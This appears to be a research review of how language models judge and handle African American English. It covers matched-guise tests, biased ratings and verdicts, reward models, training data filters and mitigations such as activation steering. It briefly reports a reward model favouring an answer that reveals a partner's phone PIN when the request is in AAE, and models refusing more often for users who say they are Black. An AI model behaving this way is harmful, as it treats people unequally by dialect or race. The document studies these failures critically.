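To test whether language models judge people by dialect, researchers give a model the same content in AAE and SAE and compare what it predicts about the writer. Models up to GPT-4 linked AAE with insulting adjectives, less prestigious jobs and harsher verdicts, although the prompts never mentioned race. More recent models still rate AAE writers lower when researchers ask them directly. These tests are artificial, and none was run on a hiring, housing or court system in actual use.

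### The matched-guise test

In a matched-guise test, listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects and judge the character of each speaker. The psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues published the original version in 1960. In the strictest form, one person who speaks both varieties makes both recordings and the listeners aren't told, so differences between voices can't explain the ratings. Baugh's calls to landlords, described earlier, used the same idea but measured appointments instead of ratings.

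Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test to language models. They put a text into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [text] tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. One of their texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up" in AAE and "I am so happy when I wake up" in SAE. For n such pairs, the score of a word x is

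q(x) = (1/n) × Σ ln [ P(x | AAE text) / P(x | SAE text) ]

A positive score means the model links the word more strongly with AAE than with SAE, and a negative score means the reverse. Here is an invented example with two pairs and the word "lazy".

| Pair | Probability of "lazy" after AAE | Probability after SAE | ln of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | −0.22 |

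The score is (0.69 − 0.22) / 2, or about 0.24, so "lazy" is on average about 26% more likely after AAE. If "intelligent" scores −0.46 on the same pairs, the model associates AAE writers with "lazy" more than with "intelligent", by a margin of 0.24 − (−0.46) = 0.70. Hofmann and colleagues calculate the strength of a stereotype by subtracting the average score of the other adjectives from the average score of the stereotypical ones.

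In the example, "lazy" never has a probability above 0.6%. A model with these numbers would hardly ever call anyone lazy, whatever the dialect.

### Old stereotypes in models up to GPT-4

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released between 2019 and 2023. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations and unpaired tweets from TwitterAAE. The adjectives came from studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. The table compares some of the human choices with GPT-4's strongest associations.

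| Who or what produced the list | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| People asked about African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People asked about African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, given the word "Black" | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, given AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

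The older models' lists for AAE were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy", in varying order. Across the models whose full rankings were available, the associations were closest to the human answers from 1933 and furthest from those from 2012. Hofmann and colleagues call this prejudice covert because the prompt never names a race.

They also conclude that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any researchers have recorded from people. That comparison is loose, because the people were asked about a named group, while the models completed a sentence about the writer of a tweet. People who read the tweets might also have chosen harsher words. The contrast within GPT-4 is stronger evidence, because the same model produced only flattering words for Black people and only unflattering ones for AAE writers.

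Training with human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards replies that people prefer, may have widened this contrast. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which lacked this training, with GPT-3.5, which had it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top adjectives for Black people rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while for AAE writers it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. This comparison of only two models shows that the training failed to remove the covert prejudice, but not that it made the prejudice worse. Larger models predicted AAE text better than smaller ones but had stronger covert stereotypes.

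### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues also replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4% to 5% less likely after AAE than after SAE. The models linked "psychologist", "professor" and "economist" least strongly with AAE, and "cook", "soldier" and "guard" were among the occupations they linked most strongly. Jobs with stronger links to AAE tended to have lower prestige in an American survey, though the strength of the link accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in prestige. For GPT-3.5 alone, the relationship was not statistically significant.

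For the criminal cases, the researchers wrote a prompt that described someone accused of a crime, quoted a text as the person's statement, and ended with "He should be". They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "convicted" and "acquitted". Because one word may be more likely whatever the defendant says, they corrected for each word's probability without any statement and counted the word with the higher corrected probability as the verdict. In a second prompt, they described a first-degree murderer and compared "life" with "death".

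Overall, the models convicted 68.7% of the time for AAE and 62.1% for SAE, and chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), an earlier version of Hofmann and colleagues' article, gives separate figures for each model, some of which are in the table.

| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
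|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 55.8% | 56.0% | 45.7% | 35.6% |
| RoBERTa base | 82.1% | 77.7% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa large | 63.3% | 44.2% | 42.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The gap in convictions was larger for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in the overall figures. But two small models, RoBERTa base and T5 base, chose the death sentence less often for speakers of AAE.

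The statements were tweets that had nothing to do with any crime. Hofmann and colleagues left out all evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, and they acknowledge that the tasks are constructed. Their results show that the models associated AAE with guilt, but we can't use those results to predict how often dialect would change the verdict of a system with a full case file. The evidence might outweigh the effect of dialect, but in a close case it might not, because a small shift in probability can be enough to change the verdict.

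### Dialect or untidy text?

A model could also be reacting to unusual spelling in the AAE tweets, or to swearing that the SAE versions leave out, a problem Harvey and colleagues found in pairs of this kind.

Hofmann and colleagues ran several controls, all on the three oldest model families (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5). They damaged the SAE tweets by randomly adding, deleting and replacing words and letters, with a 25% chance for each word. The damaged texts were much harder for the models to predict than the AAE tweets, but the stereotypes were only about half as strong (0.048 against 0.097). So a general reaction to errors can explain at most part of the effect. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the stereotypes in the damaged text to the overlap between random damage and real AAE features, such as a missing "is". An invented error that AAE doesn't have, "he am going", produced no stereotypes.

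The researchers also compared dialects, using stories that Ziems and colleagues had converted into each dialect by rule. The stereotypes had a strength of 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, the last of which was too small to distinguish from zero. This is weaker evidence than the test with damaged text. For T5, even the AAE result was not significant, and for RoBERTa, Indian English came close to AAE. The researchers also found that sentences with more AAE features produced stronger stereotypes. The conversion program has more rules for AAE than for Indian English, so some of the difference may come from how much it changed the text.

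The test of single features avoids most of these problems, because the two sentences in each pair are short, clean and nearly identical.

| Feature | Example pair | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | she be drinking / she's usually drinking | 0.111 |
| "Finna" | she finna help / she's gonna help | 0.070 |
| Unstressed "been" | she been pulling / she's been pulling | 0.062 |
| Null copula | she parking / she's parking | 0.058 |
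| "Ain't" | she ain't walking / she isn't walking | 0.054 |
| "-in" for "-ing" | chattin / chatting | 0.049 |
| "Stay" for a habit | she stay writing / she's usually writing | 0.044 |
| Missing verb ending | she sing / she sings | 0.013 |

All eight averages were significantly above zero. "Fixin to", a Southern relative of "finna", scored 0.033, about half as much. The effects are small in absolute terms. With natural logarithms, 0.054 means that "ain't" made the stereotypical adjectives about 5% more likely relative to the others. The list leaves out negative concord, which *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* later identified as the strongest trigger of models' preference for SAE. It also leaves out multiple modals and double comparatives, so these results don't show how models judge someone who says "might could" or "more happier".

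### Answers instead of probabilities

Most chatbot users see only the answer, so a difference between two small probabilities may never affect what they see. Later researchers have examined the ratings, yes-or-no answers, completed sentences and schoolwork marks that models produce.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with yes-or-no questions about the writers of short texts. Törnberg wrote 15 brief self-introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in SAE, then made AAE versions by adding features such as habitual "be", "ain't" and negative concord. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed from SAE to AAE, averaged over the models.

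| Question | Change (points) | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

These gaps are far larger than the shifts in Hofmann's probabilities. The largest is also the hardest to interpret, because a "professional tone" usually means SAE and a no may only reflect that convention, even if the convention is unfair. That defence doesn't apply to questions about the person. Llama 4 Maverick linked 22% of the AAE introductions with prison and none of the SAE ones.

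The 19 models agreed, but all of them were tested on the same few texts, so the study can't show how models would respond to other AAE writing. The introductions also contained almost no information. Sentences like "Routine suits me fine" gave the models little except the wording on which to base a hiring judgment, whereas a real application would include qualifications.

Törnberg gave the models ten texts at a time and mixed the two dialects, which may have enlarged the gaps. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of effect directly in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann's team and asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and incoherence. The models rated each tweet either alone or alongside its version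 in the other dialect.

They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If SAE tweets scored 0.3 points higher on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, d would be 0.6. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated SAE higher on the good traits and lower on the bad ones, with an effect size (d) of 0.59 to 0.69 for articulation. Most gaps grew when the models saw tweets in pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, d was above 0.5 for eight of the twelve traits with single tweets and eleven with pairs, and its average d rose by about 52%. Other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently. Still, the finding matters for software that ranks job applicants, which has to compare them.

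The models rated the tweets rather than the people who wrote them, and a low score for articulation may partly reflect spelling. Kondapally and colleagues also caution that their results don't translate directly into decisions, since institutions often have a person review a model's output before acting on it.

The researchers tried to reduce the gaps by training Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. With single tweets, the gaps shrank for about half of the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. With pairs of tweets, the gaps shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Telling a model to be fair also narrowed many gaps, but the results varied from run to run.

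### Sounding Black and saying so

A model can pass a racial bias test that swaps names on otherwise identical texts and still penalise the dialect. When Törnberg ran this kind of test, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names slightly more hireable than people with typically white ones, by 3 points on average. The difference was too small to be significant for any single model, but it ran in the opposite direction from the 30-point penalty for AAE. He suggests that developers have corrected for names because auditors check them.

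Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling the tweets as SAE or AAE widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when the tweets appeared side by side. With single tweets, the labels narrowed the gaps for two of the three models. They say the wider gaps contradict Hofmann's finding that models speak well of Black people when a prompt mentions race. The two results are compatible, because naming a dialect can elicit opinions about it that naming a group doesn't.

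Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, studied how models treat the user rather than how they describe a writer. They had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B complete the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and others gave the instruction in AAE or Singaporean English. Across about 26,600 responses, the models refused more often when the user said he was Black, and very rarely when the instruction was in dialect. Replies to the dialect prompts were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, but more negative on sensitive topics, especially politics and religion.

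So dialect doesn't always lead to worse service. But the AAE condition used only one instruction, which begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and contains a garbled phrase that no speaker would use. It suggests a casual, joking user as much as an AAE speaker, and casualness alone might make a model less cautious. A casual SAE instruction would have been a useful comparison. The prompts that stated an identity also gave the user's sex and occupation, but the dialect prompts did not.

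Race and prestige are hard to separate when comparing AAE with SAE, because AAE is both associated with Black speakers and widely looked down on. A 2025 study by Bui and colleagues, cited by Kondapally and colleagues, found that models also attach negative traits to speakers of German dialects, so low prestige may be enough to produce some bias without any link to Black speakers. To help separate race from prestige, Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in each of the four varieties. They measured how strongly ten openly available models linked the writer, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady"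 and "corrupt". Across more than half a million scores, the models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah explains that the bias "sits in the probabilities the model assigns to words" and not in the final text, so ordinary tests of output will miss it. This is not always true, because Törnberg and Kondapally's team found bias in the output itself. Biased probabilities could harm people if software used them to make decisions. A landlord who reads a model's summary of an application would not see the probabilities, but rental software that used the probability of "reliable" as a score could deny an applicant a flat because of a small difference.

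### Marking schoolwork

Automated marking is a more realistic test, because teachers already use software for it and each answer has content that the model should be judging. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, describe earlier work in which researchers added AAE features to essays and asked GPT-4 to mark them. They report that GPT-4's marks were slightly less biased than those of human graders, but its written feedback was worse. It misidentified parts of speech and tended to criticise sentences that contained AAE. Asking it to assume that students had been told to write in their own voice reduced these problems but did not remove them.

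In a 2025 study, Siedahmed and colleagues collected 394 real maths answers from schools with many African American pupils, mostly in the South. Each answer contained negative concord, habitual "be", a verb such as "is" with a plural subject, or "done" for "did", as in "I done it this way". This last form is different from perfective "done" and also occurs in many other varieties. They made a copy of each answer with only that feature changed to SAE, and GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4.

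| Instructions to GPT-4o | Original answers | Copies with one feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme only | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Marking scheme and a request not to penalise AAE | 1.70 | 1.67 |

The differences between the original answers and the copies were not significant with either set of instructions. With the marking scheme alone, a penalty of more than about 0.13 points is unlikely. The study could probably have set a tighter limit, because its margin of error is as wide as one would expect from two unrelated groups of answers, not matched pairs. Most of the copies kept other non-standard forms and spelling mistakes, so GPT-4o was still marking non-standard English in both versions. The result is good news about single features, but it is weaker evidence about pupils who write in AAE throughout.

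The average score rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the copies when the researchers added the request not to penalise AAE, but they also changed the marking scheme. The plain version reserved the top mark for correct work with a complete explanation, while the version with the request asked only for complete and correct work. Pupils who gave a right answer and a thin explanation could therefore have gained a mark for a reason unrelated to dialect, which would also explain why the copies gained nearly as much.

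At least one corrected copy changed the mathematics as well as the grammar. A pupil had written that "no one can't pay no more than 12$", which in a variety with negative concord means that nobody can pay more than $12. The correction changed the meaning to anyone can pay more than $12, so a grader would have been right to mark the two answers differently.

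## Where the failures come from and what reduces them

Developers first train a chatbot to predict text from billions of web pages, then train it on sample answers, and finally adjust it towards replies that people like. The web pages contain very little AAE, and the scoring programs that developers use in the last stage make more mistakes on it. Few researchers have changed the data and checked whether the finished model improved, so most explanations of the failures are inferences. Several fixes help, but some lower a model's scores on SAE. AAE speakers also disagree about whether software should write in their dialect.

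### AAE in pretraining text

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 open collections of pretraining text, the text a model first learns from. They used the classifier behind TwitterAAE to count the documents whose most likely label was AAE. These made up 0.007% to 0.18% of the general-use collections and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the Black share of the US population, about 14%. That comparison exaggerates the shortage, since many AAE speakers write in SAE and much of the web comes from other countries. But the classifier also counted many documents as AAE that contain none. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had found in C4, a collection that Google researchers built from web pages. They recognised AAE features in 45% of the texts to which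 the classifier gave an AAE probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave more than 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or artists' names.

Some of the AAE in C4 is song lyrics or imitation of the dialect. About 12% of the documents labelled AAE shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip-hop lyrics, though a run that short can also be an ordinary phrase. Where the speakers recognised AAE features, they judged 51% of the texts unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-made, and others came from companies imitating the dialect, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". A model trained on such text learns from a skewed sample of AAE, which may be one reason the models described earlier relied on stock phrases.

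Developers also filter the text before training. C4's developers removed every page containing a word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. A second version of C4 keeps those pages, so the filter's effect can be calculated. The filter removed about 37% of the documents that the classifier labelled AAE, but less than 8% of all documents. It also changed the mix of AAE features. The null copula was the most frequent before filtering and much rarer afterwards.

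Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, which score pages for language, toxicity or quality. They compared scores for web pages that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAE with scores for pages it rated at least 80% likely to be white Americans' English. Thirteen filters gave the AAE pages lower scores and would therefore remove them more often. The test has a weakness, because the speakers had found AAE features in fewer than a third of the C4 pages rated that likely to be AAE. If many of the "AAE" pages were lists of search terms, a good filter should remove them. In a second test, on text known to come from AAE sources, 11 of the filters gave interview transcripts higher scores than tweets or lyrics. The researchers suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, since transcripts of everyday talk are rare online.

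The study did not train a model on more or better AAE data, so it can't show how much the shortage contributes to the errors described in earlier sections.

### Reward models

In the last stage of training, developers collect people's choices between two answers to the same question and train a second program, a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model scores each answer, and developers adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 openly available reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the questions and answers to AAE with Ziems and colleagues' rules, then respelled some words to imitate pronunciation.

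A reward model is right when it scores the better answer higher. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One question asked for the PIN of the user's partner's phone. When the question was in SAE, a reward model scored the refusal higher, but when it became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model gave the higher score to the answer that supplied a number.

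These figures rely on the assumption that the better answer is still better after conversion, but the rules sometimes change a sentence's meaning. The 4-point fall is small enough that such errors could account for part of it.

Mire and colleagues also compared AAE and SAE versions of the same reply. All 17 reward models scored the SAE version higher. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 after questions in AAE and from 0.39 to 0.96 after questions in SAE, so the dialect of the question made little difference. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAE in SAE. GPT-3.5 did this in Fleisig and colleagues' tests, but Mire and colleagues could not test OpenAI's reward models because they are private.

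The reward models may have given the converted AAE texts lower scores because the wording was awkward. In an earlier check of the respelling program, AAE speakers had rated its output 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues therefore scored 2,365 pairs of AAE and SAE texts written by people. Six reward models favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear difference. Most of these texts were tweets with no question before them, unlike the reward models' training data. Still, it is unclear whether the reward models penalise AAE in general or mainly AAE produced by the respelling program.

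### Which causes researchers have tested

To test a cause, a researcher has to change it and see whether the failure changes too. Two of the explanations for poor performance on AAE are backed by this kind of experiment.

| Suspected cause | Evidence so far | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Too little AAE in pretraining text | Counts in open collections | More AAE would improve the model |
| Filters that remove AAE | Lower scores for pages labelled AAE | The filters react to dialect and not to spam |
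| Errors in reward models | Lower accuracy on converted AAE | Chatbots pick up the errors |
| Annotators who don't know AAE | Experiment: fewer "offensive" labels after a reminder about dialect | The new labels are correct |
| Too little AAE speech | Experiment: a smaller error gap after extra training | The gain extends to long conversations |

In the speech experiment, Garg and colleagues at Google used their dialect classifier to pick out likely AAE from a large store of untranscribed spoken search queries. They had the recogniser transcribe these queries, then trained it on its own transcripts. The gap in word error rate between AAE and mainstream American English shrank by 38.5%, from 1.3 points to about 0.8, without a loss on mainstream speech. The method is cheap because it needs no human transcribers, but the recogniser also learns from its own transcription errors. If it writes "I'll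 be" for habitual "I be", training on that transcript will reinforce the error.

New recordings with human transcripts avoid this problem but cost more. In 2025 Howard University and Google presented Project Elevate Black Voices, a collection of about 600 hours of speech from Black Americans in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and controls who may use them, which addresses a common worry about companies taking a community's speech without its consent. The collection is nearly four times the size of CORAAL but a tiny fraction of the size of Whisper's training audio, so it will probably be used mainly to test speech recognisers and adjust ones that already work.

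### Converted text, adapters and translation

The simplest fix for language models is to use a program to convert questions with known answers from SAE to AAE, then train the model on both versions. This encourages the model to treat "She doesn't have any money" and "She don't have no money" alike. The method can produce any amount of data at almost no cost, but *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* notes that it can lower accuracy on SAE. The model also learns the program's exaggerated version of AAE.

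A dialect adapter is a small add-on to a model whose original numbers stay fixed. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, developers replace each chosen matrix W with

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With B 8 columns wide and A 8 rows high, the adapter adds only 64,000. Training just these numbers is much cheaper than retraining the model, and developers can remove the adapter when a user writes SAE. Someone has to decide when to switch it on, and each variety needs its own training data. According to *DiaLLM*, earlier dialect adapters such as TADA and HyperLoRA aimed at understanding dialect and left writing aside.

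Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use a second model to translate the user's AAE into SAE before the chatbot receives it. This works even with chatbots whose inner workings are secret, but it exposes the user to the translator's errors. If the translator turns "he be working" into "he is working", the chatbot receives only the mistranslation. Translation also removes the dialect, so it can't help someone who wants a poem edited or a message continued in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that translation erases the dialect without reducing the bias against it.

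### Activation steering

The same paper proposes a repair that needs neither retraining nor translation. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs. The researchers did this in five steps:

1. They ran 7,000 AAE openings and their SAE translations through the model and recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
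2. At each layer, they subtracted the SAE state from the AAE state, averaged the differences and shrank the result to length 1. The resulting vector, v, points from SAE towards AAE. If the hidden states had only two numbers and the average difference were (3, 4), its length would be 5 and v would be (0.6, 0.8).
3. They looked for the layers that affect the choice of dialect. They took 1,200 sentences and added random noise to the numbers representing the AAE forms. Then they restored the original numbers at one layer at a time and measured how far this moved the probabilities towards an AAE ending. They kept the four layers with the largest movement.
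4. They gave each of the four layers a weight, w, equal to its share of the total movement. If the movements were 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weights would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.
5. While the model ran, they added the vector to the hidden state, h, of every token at those layers:

h′ = h + β × w × v

The strength, β, is the same for all four layers. The researchers chose it separately for each model, from values between 0.1 and 1, to shift the dialect without damaging the model's SAE. They then tested the models on 2,000 new pairs of tweets. The table shows the percentage of AAE openings after which each model chose the AAE ending. The second column shows results with a prompt containing four worked examples, and the third shows results with a low-rank adapter trained on endings that matched the dialect of the opening.

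| Model | Unchanged | Prompt | Adapter | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.6 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |

Steering raised the score by 18 to 24 points, compared with 6 to 12 for the adapter. The steered models still chose the SAE ending between a third and half of the time. All the methods were tested on the same items, so the ranking is fair, but the size of the gain depends on the test. Cutting the tweets at a different point raised Phi-4's score by 20 points without steering, about as much as steering did.

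Steering also raised the share of tweets that received the same sentiment label in AAE and SAE by 4 to 14 points, while the adapter raised it by at most 5. Steering made SAE text less than 5% harder to predict for five of the six models, but 19% harder for Phi-3. Scores on general knowledge and school maths, tested in SAE, changed by no more than 2.5 points in either direction. Too much steering is harmful, however. In a preliminary test, the highest strength cut Phi-4's rate of choosing SAE endings after SAE openings from 89% to 68%.

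Three AAE speakers on the research team did a blind comparison of steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the writer's dialect 73% of the time and the unsteered one 10% of the time. They also marked 35% of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated AAE, but only 5% of the steered ones. The 35% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim that models default to SAE, since such models should write too little AAE to exaggerate it. The unsteered models may often have been producing AAE, but badly.

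Each v has length 1, the weights add up to 1 and β is never more than 1, so the changes are tiny compared with the hidden states, which in models of this size are usually at least tens of times longer. It is surprising that such small changes alter about a fifth of the choices, and the result needs replication by another team. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have. The researchers did not test whether steering helps a model answer questions in AAE or judge AAE writers more fairly.

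### Understanding a dialect and writing it

A model can get better at reading a dialect without getting better at writing it. *DiaLLM*, published in July 2026, examined this by training three small models in stages and testing them after each stage. Its target varieties were Australian, Indian and Northern British English, but its tests included VALUE, the AAE version of the GLUE tasks. In one branch, the models trained first on about 20 million tokens from 18 regional varieties of English and then on sample answers in SAE. The table shows the average scores on GLUE and VALUE.

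| Model and stage | SAE (GLUE) | AAE (VALUE) | Dialect gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, original | 68.4 | 56.1 | 12.3 |
| After regional English | 59.1 | 50.3 | 8.8 |
| After sample answers | 64.0 | 65.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 52.9 | 43.2 | 9.7 |
| After regional English | 46.6 | 38.8 | 7.8 |
| After sample answers | 49.3 | 43.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 62.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 |
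| After regional English | 50.6 | 42.3 | 8.3 |
| After sample answers | 50.8 | 43.7 | 7.1 |

The dialect gap shrank in all three models, but only Qwen became much better at AAE. Gemma's gap narrowed because its SAE score fell by 12 points while its AAE score fell by 9. A developer who reported only the gap could present this decline as progress.

Another branch trained the models on sample answers that Multi-VALUE had converted into one of the target varieties. This did not help consistently with AAE. Compared with training on the SAE answers, it raised Gemma's VALUE score by 5 to 7 points and Llama's by about 2 to 5, but lowered Qwen's by 7 to 13.

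The final stage, which adjusts a model with rewards or preferred answers, hardly changed the benchmark scores but visibly changed the writing. The reward in two of the three methods was

R = 0.8 × D + 0.1 × M₁ + 0.1 × M₂

M₁ and M₂ measure how well an answer keeps the meaning of a reference answer. To compute D, a detector gives a probability to each dialect feature from eWAVE. D is the logarithm of 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so it grows with every feature the model adds. The GRPO method raised D the most, but judges considered its answers the least dialectal in a three-way comparison. For Indian and Northern British English, people gave about half of their votes to DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and uses no such score. Only two people judged each variety, and they often disagreed, but an AI judge also ranked GRPO last.

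These results suggest why a model that understands a dialect may still write it badly. To answer a question written in a dialect, a model only has to recognize the same meaning in different words, and more exposure to varied English can teach that. To write the dialect, it has to give the dialect's forms a higher probability than the SAE ones, in the right places and at a natural rate. eWAVE doesn't record where in a conversation a speaker would use those forms, so a model rewarded for the number of forms can score well with sentences that no speaker would say. One of the Northern British answers, for example, referred to advice that aligned "with me core values". It is an inference that AAE would follow the same pattern, but it fits De Timmerman and colleagues' finding that the model best at detecting AAE wrote the least of it.

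### Should a model write AAE?

Getting a model to choose AAE endings more often is an improvement only if AAE speakers want software to write that way. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use writing tools. Each participant wrote some gossip as if texting a best friend. The researchers looked at Google Docs' corrections with the participant, then asked ChatGPT to continue the story in the same style.

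Many participants resented software that changed their words. One expected a spelling checker to turn "fleek", from the slang phrase "on fleek", into "flake", and said of such tools that "it wasn't built for us". Participants disagreed about whether software should imitate AAE. Two wanted it to converse in AAE because that would include more people. Another found ChatGPT's continuation "almost disrespectful" and compared it to Black characters' speech in 1970s films. She didn't want a machine to repeat her community's language to her, but thought AI should understand AAE and perhaps reply in it, if it could avoid stereotypes. The group was small and mostly young, and the lead researcher recruited partly through his own social networks, so the responses show a range of opinions but not how common each one is.

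Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, asked twelve AAE speakers at a university to rate dialogue in SAE and AAE. They took 100 written conversations between a person and someone in a role such as doctor or shop assistant, and had three language models rewrite the lines for that role in light, medium or heavy AAE. The SAE version scored best on every measure, especially trustworthiness and suitability for the role, and heavy AAE scored worst. The models had made the dialect heavier mainly by respelling words to suggest pronunciation, so the raters may have been rejecting the spelling more than the grammar.

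The results changed when the assistant spoke aloud. Eight raters preferred an African American voice to a standard American one, and the best combination was an African American voice speaking SAE sentences. They also rated light AAE in that voice above the standard voice for warmth and for similarity to themselves. In each conversation, however, the person wrote SAE or spoke with a standard American voice while the assistant used AAE, so Finch and colleagues did not test a chatbot that matches its user. Many people would find that mismatch odd even if they would welcome AAE in reply to their own.

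For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans about seven settings. The table shows how many chose each option.

| Setting | Always SAE | User can switch | Match the user automatically | Always AAE | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing text messages | 22 | 34 | 34 | 7 | 7 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 35 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 32 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
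| Professional assistant | 35 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Teaching avatar | 40 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Customer service | 43 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Completing emails | 72 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

In five of the seven settings, more than half of the respondents wanted AAE available in some form. Few wanted it all the time, and 72 wanted email software to write only SAE. Text messages and emails both contain the user's own words, so the difference in preferences probably comes from who reads them. People who expect a landlord or manager to judge their dialect have good reason to keep it out of an email.

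The study also gives some evidence that models can write acceptable AAE. In 8,654 judgements, 228 Black Americans rated continuations by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral about as authentic as real interviews and tweets, and on average neither offensive nor mocking. The models' prompts included examples of real AAE, which most users would not supply. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4o mini's continuations of interviews scored 1.18 for containing AAE features, while the speakers' own words scored 0.18, which could mean that the model overdid the dialect. Raters judged Llama's continuations of tweets closer to mockery than the real tweets, with averages of 0.14 and −0.79.

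*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) found a similar split among people who compared two chatbots, one of which wrote in AAE. Some called that chatbot a joke or an insult, partly because no Black person was speaking. Another said its answers "felt more like me talking".

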